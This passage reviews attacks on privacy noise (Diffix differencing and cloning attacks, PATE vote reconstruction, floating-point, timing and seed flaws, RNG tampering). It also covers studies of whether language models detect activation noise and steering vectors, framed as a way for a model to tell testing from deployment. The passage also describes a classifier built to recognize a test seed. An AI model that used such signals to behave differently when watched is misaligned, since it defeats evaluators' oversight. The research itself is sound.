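Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, found that the dynamic noise could reveal what it was supposed to protect. In their example, an attacker knows that Bob is in the database and is the only person aged 37 in ZIP code 48828, and wants to know whether he has HIV. A direct question would select at most one person, so Diffix would suppress it. The attacker instead asks for two larger counts and subtracts the second from the first:

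- people in ZIP code 48828 who do not have HIV;
- people in ZIP code 48828 who do not have HIV and are not 37.

The two groups can differ only by Bob. If he has HIV, he is in neither group, and the two queries select the same people. The static noise for the ZIP code and HIV conditions is identical in both counts, so it cancels in the subtraction. The dynamic noise for those conditions also cancels, because the people are the same. Only the static and dynamic noise for "not 37" remains, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2.

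If Bob does not have HIV, he is in the first group and missing from the second. The true counts then differ by 1, which would be hard to detect under the noise. His presence also changes every dynamic seed, so none of the dynamic noise cancels, and the variance of the difference is 6 instead of 2. The attacker therefore learns about Bob mainly from how far apart the answers are.

An attacker who knows more about Bob can use more conditions, which adds more noise. With k known attributes, the variance is 2 if he has HIV and 2k + 2 if he does not, which is 12 for k = 5. A difference of 6 between the two answers would then be more than a thousand times as likely if Bob did not have HIV. With two Laplace answers at ε = 0.1, the likelihood ratio could never exceed 1.22.

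Sticky noise keeps the attacker from learning more by repeating the same pair of queries, but the attacker can still ask nearly the same thing in other ways, such as negating the ZIP code instead of the age, or counting people with HIV instead of people without it. With five attributes, twenty queries give up to ten differences between paired answers, which a likelihood ratio test combines into one decision.

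Gadotti and colleagues first tried this differential attack on a synthetic dataset they built to suit it, in which five attributes single out every person but any four match a larger group. With five attributes, the attack's accuracy was 89.4% according to the paper's abstract and 92.6% according to its results section, compared with 50% for guessing. On four more realistic datasets, accuracy was only 64% to 69%, largely because Diffix suppressed many of the queries.

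The second attack, the cloning attack, avoids much of this suppression. It adds dummy conditions that do not change who is in the result, such as "not retired" in a query about 23-year-olds. Each dummy condition adds new noise. If the two queries in a pair select the same people, this noise cancels, and the difference between their answers stays the same whichever dummy conditions the attacker uses. If only one of them includes the victim, the difference varies from pair to pair. The attacker only has to check how much it varies, and can use other queries to check whether the victim is a suitable target.

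With this method, Gadotti and colleagues report inferring private attributes for at least 93% of the users in the four datasets, with an accuracy of 93.3% to 97.1% and a median of 304 queries per user. The results table gives a slightly lower figure, 91.3%, for one dataset of simulated phone records. A version limited to 32 queries per user covered 55.4% of users and was right 91.7% of the time, so a generous query limit would not have stopped the attack. The attack worked equally well on a census dataset after the researchers replaced the private attribute with random values, so it was extracting information from individual records, not just predicting income from education and job.

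The attacks work because Diffix's noise depends on the data. Its dynamic noise is a fixed function of exactly who is in the result. Laplace noise for a count has the same distribution whoever is in the database, so its size and pattern contain no information about anyone. Francis describes how even the amount of noise could reveal information through a Diffix feature that reports the standard deviation of the noise in each answer. If one employee earns far more than anyone else, the salary total for the group containing that employee needs more noise, so an analyst could discover the employee's gender by comparing the reported noise for men and women. Diffix therefore reports an approximate standard deviation that leaves out the effect of extreme values.

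### The makers' reply and later versions

Aircloak and Francis, one of its founders, acknowledged the differential attack within weeks. Imperial College London, where most of the researchers worked, quotes their assessment, based on an analysis of public datasets, that the conditions for the attack were "so rare as to be practically non-existent". The attack's low accuracy on realistic data gives this assessment some support, but they made it before the cloning attack, which needs weaker conditions that were present in all four datasets.

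Aircloak then proposed removing conditions that have little effect on a result. The Imperial group thought this might stop both attacks but objected that it was another measure that depends on the data. If Diffix always dropped the condition "age is not 15", for instance, an analyst could conclude that nobody in the database is 15.

By the time of its Dogwood version, Diffix rejected suspicious conditions instead. Francis's specification lets users exclude a value only if it is among the 200 most common in its column and shared by at least ten people, which rules out dummy conditions such as "age is not 1000". Dogwood also adds no dynamic noise for ranges, so a range that includes everyone no longer helps an attacker.

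Aircloak added other restrictions after a different attack, which does not need noise that depends on the data. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked Diffix in a test environment as part of Aircloak's bounty program. They requested counts over many different, almost random groups of people. Each noisy answer is a constraint on the unknown records, and a computer solves for the records that fit all the constraints. Theory from 2003 shows that an attacker with enough queries can reconstruct almost the whole database if the noise in each answer is much smaller than the square root of the number of records. For 10,000 records the square root is 100, and Diffix's noise was far below that. The new restrictions limited the mathematical functions that had let Cohen and Nissim select arbitrary groups.

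*Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a much simpler version. It only returns counts, and users can group people by broad categories but can no longer write their own conditions. It adds two noise values to each count, and the seed of one still depends on the set of people in the result. Elm makes it much harder to construct the pairs of queries that exploit this dependence. Its developers rate it as weaker than differential privacy with a low ε, but more useful for most purposes because it needs no budget. They argue that it is safe because the attacks they know of fail or need knowledge that an attacker is very unlikely to have. This is a reasonable way to judge a product, but unlike a proof, it does not cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

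### Noise in a model's predictions

A trained model can also leak information about the people in its training data. Developers can add privacy noise to its answers, much as a database owner does, an approach called private prediction. In the best-known design, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), developers split the private data into separate parts and train one "teacher" model on each. For each query, every teacher votes for a label, the software adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts, and the user receives only the label with the highest noisy count. Each person's record can affect only one teacher, and therefore only one vote.

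A user can often detect this noise by repeating a query, and the repeated answers can also reveal the data the noise is meant to hide. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) shows how a user can reconstruct the hidden vote counts almost perfectly from repeated queries. Suppose that 250 teachers split 150 to 100 between two labels and that the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 40, as in one of the paper's experiments. The leading label then wins about 81% of the time. A user who knows the noise level, which is public in PATE, can work backward from 81% to a margin of 50 votes. A thousand repeats would give the margin to within about three votes.

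With very little noise, the leading label would win every time, and a margin of 50 would look the same as a margin of 100. So the attack gets easier as the noise grows, as Wang and colleagues found, even though more noise means stronger differential privacy. The privacy budget didn't prevent the attack, because PATE's accounting deducts little from it for such queries.

The vote counts can reveal sensitive information about the person a query describes. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, without using information about education. The models disagreed more about people with doctorates, who were only about 1% of the dataset. On a balanced test set, guessing "doctorate" whenever fewer than 75% of the models agreed was right 75% of the time. This does not violate differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data rather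 than the person the query describes.

The budget is a more serious problem for language models, because each token is a separate release. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that private prediction uses up some of the budget with every token it generates, while private fine-tuning uses it only during training. Some methods protect the prompt instead of the training data. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) limits how much sensitive words in a document can affect the text a model writes from it. Setting ε to 0 hides those words entirely, and larger values give better text. The output's perplexity, a standard measure of how predictable text is to a model, was six times better than that of related methods.

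Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, limit the noise by adding it only where it is needed. They made 128 selections from about 2,000 private documents, with each document in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tuned a copy of the small language model GPT-2 on each selection. One copy, chosen at random, is the real one, and its identity is secret. For every token, the software compares the predictions of all 128 copies. If they agree, the token reveals nothing about which copy is real, and the software adds no noise. If they disagree, it adds noise to the real copy's prediction, in an amount that depends on the disagreement.

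Like Diffix's noise, this noise varies with the data, but the proof accounts for this. The amount depends on how all 128 candidates vote, which the proof assumes the attacker already knows, and on earlier outputs, whose leakage the budget covers. It does not depend directly on which candidate is real, whereas Diffix's dynamic noise depends directly on whether Bob is in the result.

The system guarantees PAC privacy, not differential privacy, which means it limits how much an attacker's guesses can improve, given an assumption about how the secret was drawn. Each token may reveal at most 2⁻³² nats of information. After a million tokens, the total is at most 0.00023 nats, and an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a given document is in the real selection rises from 50% to no more than 51.08% (50% + √(0.00023/2)). At this setting, the system kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning.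 At equal bounds on such guessing, it kept 98% of the benefit it would have had without noise, whereas PMixED, an earlier differentially private method, kept at most 56%, which fell to 1% to 3% by a million tokens. These results come from a small, old model, and running 128 copies of a large one for every token would take a lot of computation. The guarantee also does not stop a model from reproducing memorized text. In one test, the system produced a planted string at about the same rate whether or not the real copy had memorized it.

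A user would find this noise harder to identify than PATE's. A classifier that labels the same picture differently on two occasions is clearly behaving randomly, but a language model's answers normally vary anyway because of sampling and rounding. The model itself has a chance to notice the noise, because each released token becomes part of the text it reads next, and the noise changed up to 52% of the tokens at positions where the copies disagreed. But the text is still likely to look plausible to the model, because the software only releases tokens that at least one copy voted for.

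*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses randomized smoothing to protect privacy. If every input within a certain radius gets the same label, an observer cannot tell from the label which of them the user sent. This guarantee covers the details of the query, whereas differential privacy covers the training records. In practice, smoothing also cut the success rate of an attack that reconstructs typical faces from a face classifier by watching how the labels respond to small changes, from 73% to 4%. At a setting where the attack still succeeded 21% of the time, the smoothed classifier was 98.4% accurate, while a model trained with privacy noise was only 61.7% accurate at a similar level of protection. Smoothing did not stop attackers from training a copy of the model on its answers. As in any smoothed system, the noise in the base classifier's inputs is a possible sign that it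 is deployed.

### Noise used only in training

The training method in that comparison is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the most common way to give a model a differential privacy guarantee. At each training step, DP-SGD computes how each example would change the model's weights, shrinks any change that is too large, and adds Gaussian noise to the combined update. The guarantee covers the finished weights and anything computed from them, so the owner can answer any number of queries without using more of the privacy budget.

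Privacy noise reduces accuracy. In *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026) tested DP-SGD on models that classify sensor data on small devices. Response times stayed close to those of unprotected models, but on one dataset accuracy fell by up to 35% for a larger network and by less than 18% for a smaller one.

A classifier trained with DP-SGD adds no fresh noise when it answers, so sending it the same picture twice will produce the same label, apart from rare rounding effects. The model has no noise to detect during training either, because DP-SGD adds noise to the weight updates after the model has computed its answer, whereas dropout changes the activations that produce the answer. DP-SGD permanently lowers accuracy, but the loss is the same in testing and deployment if developers test the finished model, so it does not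 distinguish the two.

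## Flaws in how defensive noise is generated

The guarantees of randomized smoothing and differential privacy assume that the noise has exactly the right distribution and that no attacker can predict it. Real software only approximates these conditions. If the approximation is poor, an observer can detect the noise in a particular answer, work out how much was added, and subtract it.

### From a seed to a noise value

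Software makes noise by running a pseudorandom number generator from a seed and using a formula to convert its whole-number output to the wanted distribution.

Many random number generators multiply the current number by a constant, add a second constant, and keep the remainder after dividing by a third. With the constants 5, 3 and 16 and the seed 7, the sequence begins 6, 1, 8, 11, 10. Dahiya and colleagues describe PCG64, the default generator in the numerical library NumPy. It applies this method to 128-bit numbers and scrambles each one into a 64-bit output. On GPUs, the machine-learning framework PyTorch uses Philox, which passes a counter through a cipher that Philox's designers weakened to make it faster.

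The software then scales each whole number to a fraction U between 0 and 1. For Laplace noise in a count, it computes ln(U)/ε and picks a sign at random. If ε is 0.1 and U is 0.33, the noise is about 11 or −11. For Gaussian noise, one common formula is √(−2 ln U₁) × cos(2πU₂), and the software multiplies the result by σ. Fractions of 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.26 before that multiplication. NumPy instead divides the bell curve into layers of equal area. Eight bits of the random number select a layer, one bit sets the sign, and the rest set the position within the layer.

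The seed fixes the whole sequence, so someone who knows the seed, the method, and how many numbers the software has already used can subtract the noise from any answer. If the hospital database returns 241 and the noise is +11, the true count is 230. The database is deterministic to this person, so the privacy guarantee set by ε does not hold against them.

A known seed can also undermine matched noise. Suppose testers of a smoothed classifier reuse one published seed so that others can reproduce their results, while the deployed system uses fresh seeds. The noise is of the same kind and strength in both settings, but only the test repeats the same patterns. A supplier who knew the seed could build a base classifier that recognizes them. The classifier could multiply a noisy 224×224 color image by a known pattern, value by value, and add up the products. If the pattern were present, the total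 would be hundreds of standard deviations above what chance would produce. Testers can prevent this by using a fresh, secret seed for each test.

### Gaps in floating-point noise

Noise that can take only certain values can reveal information about the true answer even if the seed is secret. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, gives the example of noise that is always an even number. A single noisy answer then shows whether the true count is even or odd, which distinguishes 230 from 231 however large the noise is.

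Ordinary Laplace noise has a less obvious version of this fault. If a computer could draw only the fractions 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and kept two decimal places, then with ε = 1 the size of the noise could only be 0.11, 0.22, 0.36, 0.51, 0.69, 0.92, 1.20, 1.61 or 2.30. An answer of 1.69 could come from a true count of 1, with noise of 0.69, but not from a true count of 0, because the noise is never 1.69.

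The same thing happens on real computers, though the gaps are far smaller. Many random number functions return only multiples of 2⁻⁵³, and the logarithm turns these evenly spaced values into unevenly spaced ones, so some results occur repeatedly and others never. In one of Mironov's examples, the answer 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² is possible only if the true count is 1, and 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵² only if it is 0.

When Mironov compared true counts of 0 and 1, a single answer ruled out one of them at least 35% of the time. Adding more noise did not help. In a test with ε at one millionth, which should reveal practically nothing, the figure was still almost 40%. The privacy budget did not prevent the attack either, because many such questions used up hardly any of it. Mironov extracted all 18,000 records from a database behind PINQ, an early privacy system, with fewer than 1,000 queries and a total ε below one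 millionth. All four general-purpose systems publicly available at the time had the flaw.

Rounding the noise before adding it does not help. If the software rounded the noise to multiples of 10, the last digit of each answer would be the last digit of the true count. Mironov's repair, the snapping mechanism, rounds after the addition. It rounds the noisy answer to the nearest multiple of the smallest power of two that is at least 1/ε, then keeps the result within fixed limits. Every true count then has the same set of possible answers. When ε = 0.1, that power of two is 16, so the hospital could return 224 or 240 but never 241. The rounding adds an error of at most 8, less than the noise typically adds.

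*Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (Susag and Hsu, November 2026) used a computer check to confirm both the flaw and the repair in programs that use 16-bit numbers, for which the usual method can draw only 2,048 different fractions. The tool computed the exact probability of every answer for true counts of 0 and 1. With Laplace noise, some answers were possible with one count and impossible with the other. For the snapping mechanism with ε set to 1, the tool proved that the guarantee holds for this pair of counts at a slightly weaker ε of 1.06.

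*Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (Holohan and Braghin, 2021) later proposed another repair, a sampling method that an attacker could reverse only by an impractically large search. Google's privacy library instead draws from distributions with separate, evenly spaced values. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) objects that Google's approach requires engineers to choose the rounding precision in advance and is hard to extend safely to other mechanisms. The paper proposes a method whose results are identical to drawing an exact Laplace value and rounding it up to the next number the computer can store.

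In *Are We There Yet?* (2021), Jin, McMurtry and colleagues exploited flaws in the Gaussian samplers in NumPy, PyTorch and Go. Some samplers make two noise values from the same two fractions, so an attacker who sees both values can check whether any permitted pair of fractions could have produced them. The researchers also attacked the noise that DP-SGD adds during training, and could tell whether a batch contained a particular image up to 92.56% of the time. The attack failed when the image resembled the rest of the batch.

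### Reading the noise from a clock

Another way to avoid the gaps is to use whole-number noise and no floating-point arithmetic. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) develops this approach for Gaussian noise, because a finite computer cannot store an exact sample from a continuous distribution. However, Jin and colleagues found that software for drawing whole-number noise leaked information through the time it took to run.

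The standard method simulates tosses of a weighted coin until the first head. The number of tails sets the size of the noise, and a separate random choice sets its sign. For ε = 0.1, the coin comes up tails about 90.5% of the time. Since each toss takes time, larger noise takes longer to draw. Suppose the hospital database answers 241 after a delay that corresponds to 11 tails. The true count is then 230 or 252. If a second query returns 222 after a delay that corresponds to 8 tails, the count is 214 or 230, and only 230 fits both answers.

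Real timings are less exact. Jin and colleagues ran their attack on Google's library, which replaces the coin tosses with a search that also takes longer for larger values. At one setting, they guessed the exact size of the noise 42% of the time, against 10% by chance. They then used a noisy total and its timing to guess whether one person's credit of 5,000 was included, and were right 69% of the time at ε = 1 and up to 99.65% of the time at weaker privacy settings. The attacker has to measure differences of microseconds, for instance by querying a local database or sharing a cloud machine with the database. The attack works poorly when the query's running time varies a lot, or when the software draws many noise values at once.

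The remedy is to make the time each draw takes independent of the noise it produces. Jin and colleagues padded every draw to 41 microseconds, slightly more than the longest they had measured, which increased the running time by 10.5%. Software can also draw the noise in advance, when nobody is timing it. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) instead proposes adding a random delay, chosen so that the running time has its own privacy guarantee.

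*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) is designed to protect against a dishonest server operator who can interrupt a program after each instruction and watch which parts of memory it uses. The system trains decision trees inside a protected area of the processor. It draws noise with a sampler whose steps do not depend on the value drawn, and it pads the dataset with a random number of dummy records so that the running time does not reveal the dataset's exact size.

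The operator could also restore an earlier saved state, repeat the computation with fresh noise, and average the results. MammothDP therefore records each request before starting the computation. After a crash it can repeat only the latest request, and it uses the same pseudorandom numbers, so the operator gets no new noise to average.

### Tampering with the generator

Dahiya and colleagues studied an attacker who changes the noise instead of reading it. They cite a precedent in which the US National Security Agency promoted a random number generator with a hidden weakness, and the company RSA made it the default in a widely used cryptography library. Their attacker targets a smoothed classifier's certificate, which is valid only if the noise is Gaussian.

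The crude version of the attack replaces the Gaussian noise with another distribution during certification. The researchers tried this on 500 CIFAR-10 images, of which the smoothed classifier labeled 374 correctly with proper noise. With uniform noise, only 128 of the 374 stayed correct, so a simple accuracy check would expose the attack. With half-normal noise, which is Gaussian noise with the minus signs removed, 287 stayed correct. Among images that kept their label, 28% received a certified radius more than 1.5 times too large.

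All-positive noise distorts the certificate because it brightens every copy. The copies no longer scatter in all directions around the original image, so the vote leaves out many nearby images that the classifier might get wrong. Exaggerating the radius by this much is dangerous. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice the radius.

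The covert version alters NumPy's random number generator, whose output is later converted to Gaussian noise. One bit in each 64-bit number sets the sign of a noise value. Always setting that bit to the same value produces half-normal noise, even though the other 63 bits are untouched. This overstated the radius by a factor of 81 for the most extreme image, but the radius became smaller for 24% of images. A milder version, which changes the sign bit only some of the time, overstated the radius by a factor of up to 18 and kept 363 of the 374 labels correct.

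General randomness tests can miss such a change because they treat all bits alike. One of the 15 tests in the suite published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checks whether a stream has about as many ones as zeros, and NIST recommends using it on at least 100 bits. If every 64th bit is always zero, a 100-bit stream loses on average less than one of its expected 50 ones, while chance alone typically changes the count by about five. A million-bit stream loses about 7,800 ones, while chance typically changes the count by only about 500.

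Dahiya and colleagues' results fit this calculation. At a million bits, all 1,000 streams from the strongest version failed the test, while 299 of 1,000 from the milder version passed. The milder version became detectable only above about 100,000 bits. The paper's claim that its attacks pass the NIST tests therefore holds for short streams that meet NIST's minimum length, but not for long ones.

Testing the finished noise works better. A standard test of whether 5,000 values follow a bell curve gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ for the strongest version and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the milder one. Another variant moves noise values toward zero and overstated the radius by a factor of at most six. It passed because its p-value of 0.045 was above the cutoff of 0.01, but other tests and larger samples detected it. Dahiya and colleagues want standards for machine learning to require several such tests on samples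 of about 100,000 values.

An attacker who altered the generator only on the production machine would also create a deployment signal. With σ = 0.25, all-positive noise raises the average color value by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A base classifier could detect that shift even if the testers had added Gaussian noise of the right strength.

### Insecure seeds in machine-learning software

Sabotage is often unnecessary, because many programs choose their seeds badly. Prabhu and colleagues surveyed 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries. Keras's default seed is the fixed text "global_seed", which anyone can look up. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's pool of unpredictable events, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the system time. JAX makes users supply their own seed, which helps them reproduce results but leaves security to people who may know little about it.

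The system time is a poor seed for noise because an attacker can often guess roughly when a program started. TensorFlow Federated, which trains a shared model on data from many participants, seeds some of its privacy noise this way. A participant who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has about ten million microsecond timestamps to try. They can test them all offline, recover the noise and subtract it from the shared updates.

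Privacy noise needs a cryptographically secure generator, one whose output no practical program can distinguish from true randomness. Only two of the surveyed packages, Opacus and Diffprivlib, offered one. Opacus, a privacy library for PyTorch, leaves it off by default because it is slow, and the component that provides it has had no update since 2021.

Statistical tests can miss a guessable seed, because the noise it produces can have exactly the right distribution. Prabhu and colleagues ran DeltaSiege, a tool that looks for violations of differential privacy, on Opacus, and it found about as many violations with the secure generator as without it. The tool did detect the floating-point flaw, reporting violations in nearly every run without the repair and fewer in most settings with it.

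RNGGuard, a protection against these flaws, first scans a library's source code for every function that depends on random numbers. When a program runs, its static mode replaces insecure calls with safely seeded ones and uses a cryptographically secure generator for privacy noise. Its dynamic mode also tests samples of 100 random values and warns if they do not fit the expected distribution. In a demonstration, RNGGuard detected a tampered function that returned uniform values instead of Gaussian ones.

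The static mode slows training by a tolerable amount. One pass through the training data took 22 seconds instead of 15 in ordinary training, and 16.5% longer than usual in training with privacy noise. Continuous testing slowed training much more. With privacy noise, a pass took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 seconds with every sequence tested. Running the tests in parallel with training cut this to 374 seconds, and testing only every tenth sequence cut it to 108. Prabhu and colleagues measured only training, so the slowdown may differ for noise added while a model is answering.

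Engineers can make all these repairs without giving up the defense, because the leaks come from how software generates the noise. After the repairs, the noise is still visible in a database's varying answers and a smoothed classifier's grainy images. Snapping can even make it more obvious, since a hospital's patient counts are clearly not exact if they are all multiples of 16.

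## Noise added to a language model's activations

Researchers can disturb a language model's activations and then ask the model what happened, whereas they can't ask an image classifier whether its input looks noisy. The language model's answers are the most direct evidence so far on whether a model can detect inference-time noise.

Fornasiere and colleagues at the AI safety nonprofit LawZero tested eight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families, ranging from 8 to 36 billion parameters. All eight are open-weight, so anyone can download them and change their activations. According to their technical manuals, none was trained with dropout or Gaussian noise.

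A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Fornasiere and colleagues changed both outputs in every layer, but only at the tokens of one target sentence. They applied either dropout, which sets a share p of the numbers to zero on average, or Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

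The researchers then asked a question with two possible answers, supplied the opening words "the answer is", and recorded the most likely next token. The models wrote nothing before answering, so they could not infer the disturbance from odd text in their own output. Each accuracy figure comes from at least 1,000 trials and has a standard error below 1.6 percentage points. The target sentences came from Wikipedia, but two sets of synthetic sentences gave similar results, so memorized text does not explain the findings.

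### Locating the disturbed sentence

In the easiest task, the prompt contained the same sentence twice, labeled A and B. The researchers disturbed one copy and asked the model which one they had disturbed. The text gave no clue, so without a disturbance the models scored about 50%. With a strong enough disturbance, every model reached about 80% or more, and most reached 100%. Olmo3.1-32B started below 50% because it answered "neither" when the disturbance was weak.

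The researchers used this task to set the lowest strength for their later tests. For each model, it was the last value before accuracy moved away from 50%. They set the highest strength with a comprehension test. The prompt contained two sentences on different topics, one of them disturbed, and an easy question such as which sentence was about animals. All the models answered perfectly until the disturbance became too strong. The upper limit was the last value before accuracy fell below 95%. Two of the models had these ranges:

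| Model | Dropout rate p | Gaussian noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0.003 to 0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 to 0.54 | 0.10 to 0.22 |

The noise ranges differ widely between models. At ten times the strongest noise that Llama3.1-8B could tolerate, Qwen3-32B still did no better than chance at detecting the noise. An engineer who wants to know whether a model can detect a particular defense therefore has to test that defense on that model.

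The comprehension test also shows that the disturbance did not simply lead the models to choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. That sentence was the right answer only half the time, so a model that always chose it would have scored about 50%. The models scored at least 95% throughout their ranges.

Another objection is that the disturbance lowers the probability a model assigns to a sentence, and the model then picks the less probable one. Fornasiere and colleagues found that the second copy was more probable than the first even with its activations disturbed, because a repeated sentence is easy to predict. A model that picked the less probable copy would therefore tend to choose the first and score about 50%. For most models, disturbing the second copy also made it more probable. The researchers suggest that the models may instead detect how far the activations are from their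 usual pattern, but they have not tested this.

The result did not depend much on the details of the setup. It held when the warning about a disturbance was removed from the prompt. Accuracy leveled off at about 15 tokens per sentence, but most models reached 90% with only three. Disturbing the first third of the layers worked slightly better than disturbing all of them, perhaps because the later layers could then process the effects without interference.

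### Detecting noise without a comparison

A deployed model would not usually have a clean copy of the same text for comparison. The detection task is closer to this situation because the prompt contained only one sentence. The researchers asked the model whether they had applied a perturbation, with the options "yes" and "no" in random order.

With no disturbance, no model wrongly answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the lowest strengths in each model's range, the models still answered yes at most 16.2% of the time. At the highest strengths, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for Gaussian noise. Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did worse than the other five.

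These figures give a rough likelihood ratio. A model that answers yes to 95.9% of noisy sentences and 12.6% of clean ones is 7.6 times as likely to say yes with noise as without it. For dropout, which the model detects 66% of the time, the ratio is 5.2. Suppose a defense added noise detectable at the 95.9% rate to every deployed session, and developers tested without it. A model that started with even odds could become 88% confident that it was deployed after detecting the noise once. If half of the tests also included the noise, the ratio would drop to 1.8 and the confidence to 64%.

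Noise might push a model toward "yes" whatever the question, so the researchers kept the noise and asked other yes-or-no questions. When the correct answer was no, as in "Is that sentence written in French?", no model answered yes more than 17.1% of the time, and six of the eight never exceeded 6.4%. When the correct answer was yes, most models remained accurate, though slightly less so at the highest noise strengths.

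Questions with clear answers are an easy control to pass, because a slight push toward yes won't make a model answer that an English sentence is French. Fornasiere and colleagues also asked questions with no knowable answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. The models differed widely in how often they answered yes to these, depending on each model's existing tendency. The researchers conclude that the noise alone does not explain the rise in yes answers on the detection task.

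### Telling dropout from Gaussian noise

Dropout is used mainly in training, so a model that could distinguish it from Gaussian noise would have more information about whether it is being trained than one that could only detect a disturbance. This distinction is present in the activations, since dropout sets many values to exactly zero and Gaussian noise almost never does. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple classifier trained on the activations could separate the two. They are puzzled by how a language model could connect this difference to the words "dropout" and "noise", which it has learned only from text.

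When the researchers showed one disturbed sentence and asked whether they had used dropout or Gaussian noise, most models did slightly better than chance overall. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate on both methods as the strength increased. Qwen3-32B strongly favored the answer "dropout", which it gave for 95.8% of dropout sentences at the lowest strength and 99% at the highest. It correctly answered "noise" for only 4.4% of Gaussian noise sentences at the lowest strength and 14.5% at the highest.

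Qwen3-32B's rare answer "noise" was informative despite an accuracy of only 14.5%. At the lowest strengths, the model gave this answer about as often for dropout (at most 4.2%) as for noise (4.4%). At the highest strengths, it gave it for at most 1% of dropout sentences, so the answer was at least 14 times as likely when the disturbance was noise. The preference for "dropout" seems to come from the word itself. When offered "masking" and "jitter" instead, Qwen3-32B had almost no initial preference and correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time.

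The researchers also tested whether dropout pushes a model toward whichever label comes first in a pair, and noise toward the other, regardless of what the labels mean. They tried 50 pairs of unrelated labels on the two Qwen models, including "X" and "Y", "rotation" and "permutation", and "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern.

In the last task, the prompt included up to nine pairs of labeled examples before the test sentence, each pair with one sentence under dropout and one with noise. Most models improved, and three exceeded 75% accuracy on average. Llama3.1-8B stayed near chance, and Olmo3.1-32B improved only as dropout became stronger. After a single pair, Qwen3-32B was near chance when both disturbances were weak and at least 60% accurate when both were strong, so it was not just learning which of the two was stronger.

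The researchers then swapped the labels in the examples, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". A model that treated the labels as arbitrary names would learn the swapped version equally well. Both Qwen models learned it less well, which suggests that they already associated each disturbance with its correct name. When the labels were "X" and "Y", swapping them had a much smaller effect on Qwen3-32B, and the direction of the effect depended on which disturbance was stronger.

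### When the ability appears in training

Olmo3.1-32B is useful for tracing where the ability comes from because its developers published copies of the model from each stage of training. First, pretraining teaches the model to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor the better of two answers. The final stage uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

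Even before any later training, the base model located the disturbed sentence more often than chance, and every later version exceeded 95%. Fornasiere and colleagues also tested ten checkpoints from the first part of pretraining. These stayed near chance for most of that period and improved only toward the end. They could answer simple comprehension questions well before then, so their low scores were not just a failure to follow the format.

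On the yes-or-no task, the base model answered at chance whether or not there was a disturbance, although it could locate one almost perfectly when the researchers compared only its scores for "A" and "B". After supervised fine-tuning, it answered yes more often as the disturbance became stronger. DPO then made yes answers rarer, especially on questions such as the coin toss. The researchers conclude that DPO made the model more reluctant to say yes when uncertain, without making it less sensitive to noise.

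The finished Olmo3.1-32B rarely reports a disturbance when asked whether there is one, but it can reliably locate one. A developer who asked only the yes-or-no question could wrongly conclude that the model had no access to the noise.

### Detecting steering vectors

Most earlier research on this ability used steering vectors instead of random noise. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept or behavior. To make one for "bread", researchers can record the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activations for other words. Adding the result to the residual stream makes the model more likely to talk about bread. Safety researchers also use steering to change how models behave in tests, so a model that detected steering might correctly infer that it was in a test.

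In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was no, and injecting concept vectors did not make the models say yes more often.

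*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how open-weight models detect vectors injected into their activations. In Gemma3-27B, it identifies "evidence carrier" features that respond to an injected vector and suppress "gate" features, which otherwise produce the answer "no". Removing the activation direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training a model to decline requests, or to deny having internal states, may therefore hide its ability to detect injected vectors.

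Macar and colleagues also tested the Olmo3.1-32B versions and found that the model could not tell steered from unsteered trials until DPO. The apparent conflict with LawZero's finding that this ability comes from pretraining is partly due to the question asked. Macar and colleagues asked the model whether there was an injection, and the base model also failed LawZero's yes-or-no task. The results still differ for the version after supervised fine-tuning. Its yes answers tracked random noise in LawZero's tests, but in Macar and colleagues' tests it reported injections less often in steered trials than in clean ones.

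Researchers can also train a model to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best model detected 95.5% of injections, compared with 7.9% before training, and none of the seven gave false alarms on clean inputs. Detection worked on vectors built by other methods only if those vectors pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors.

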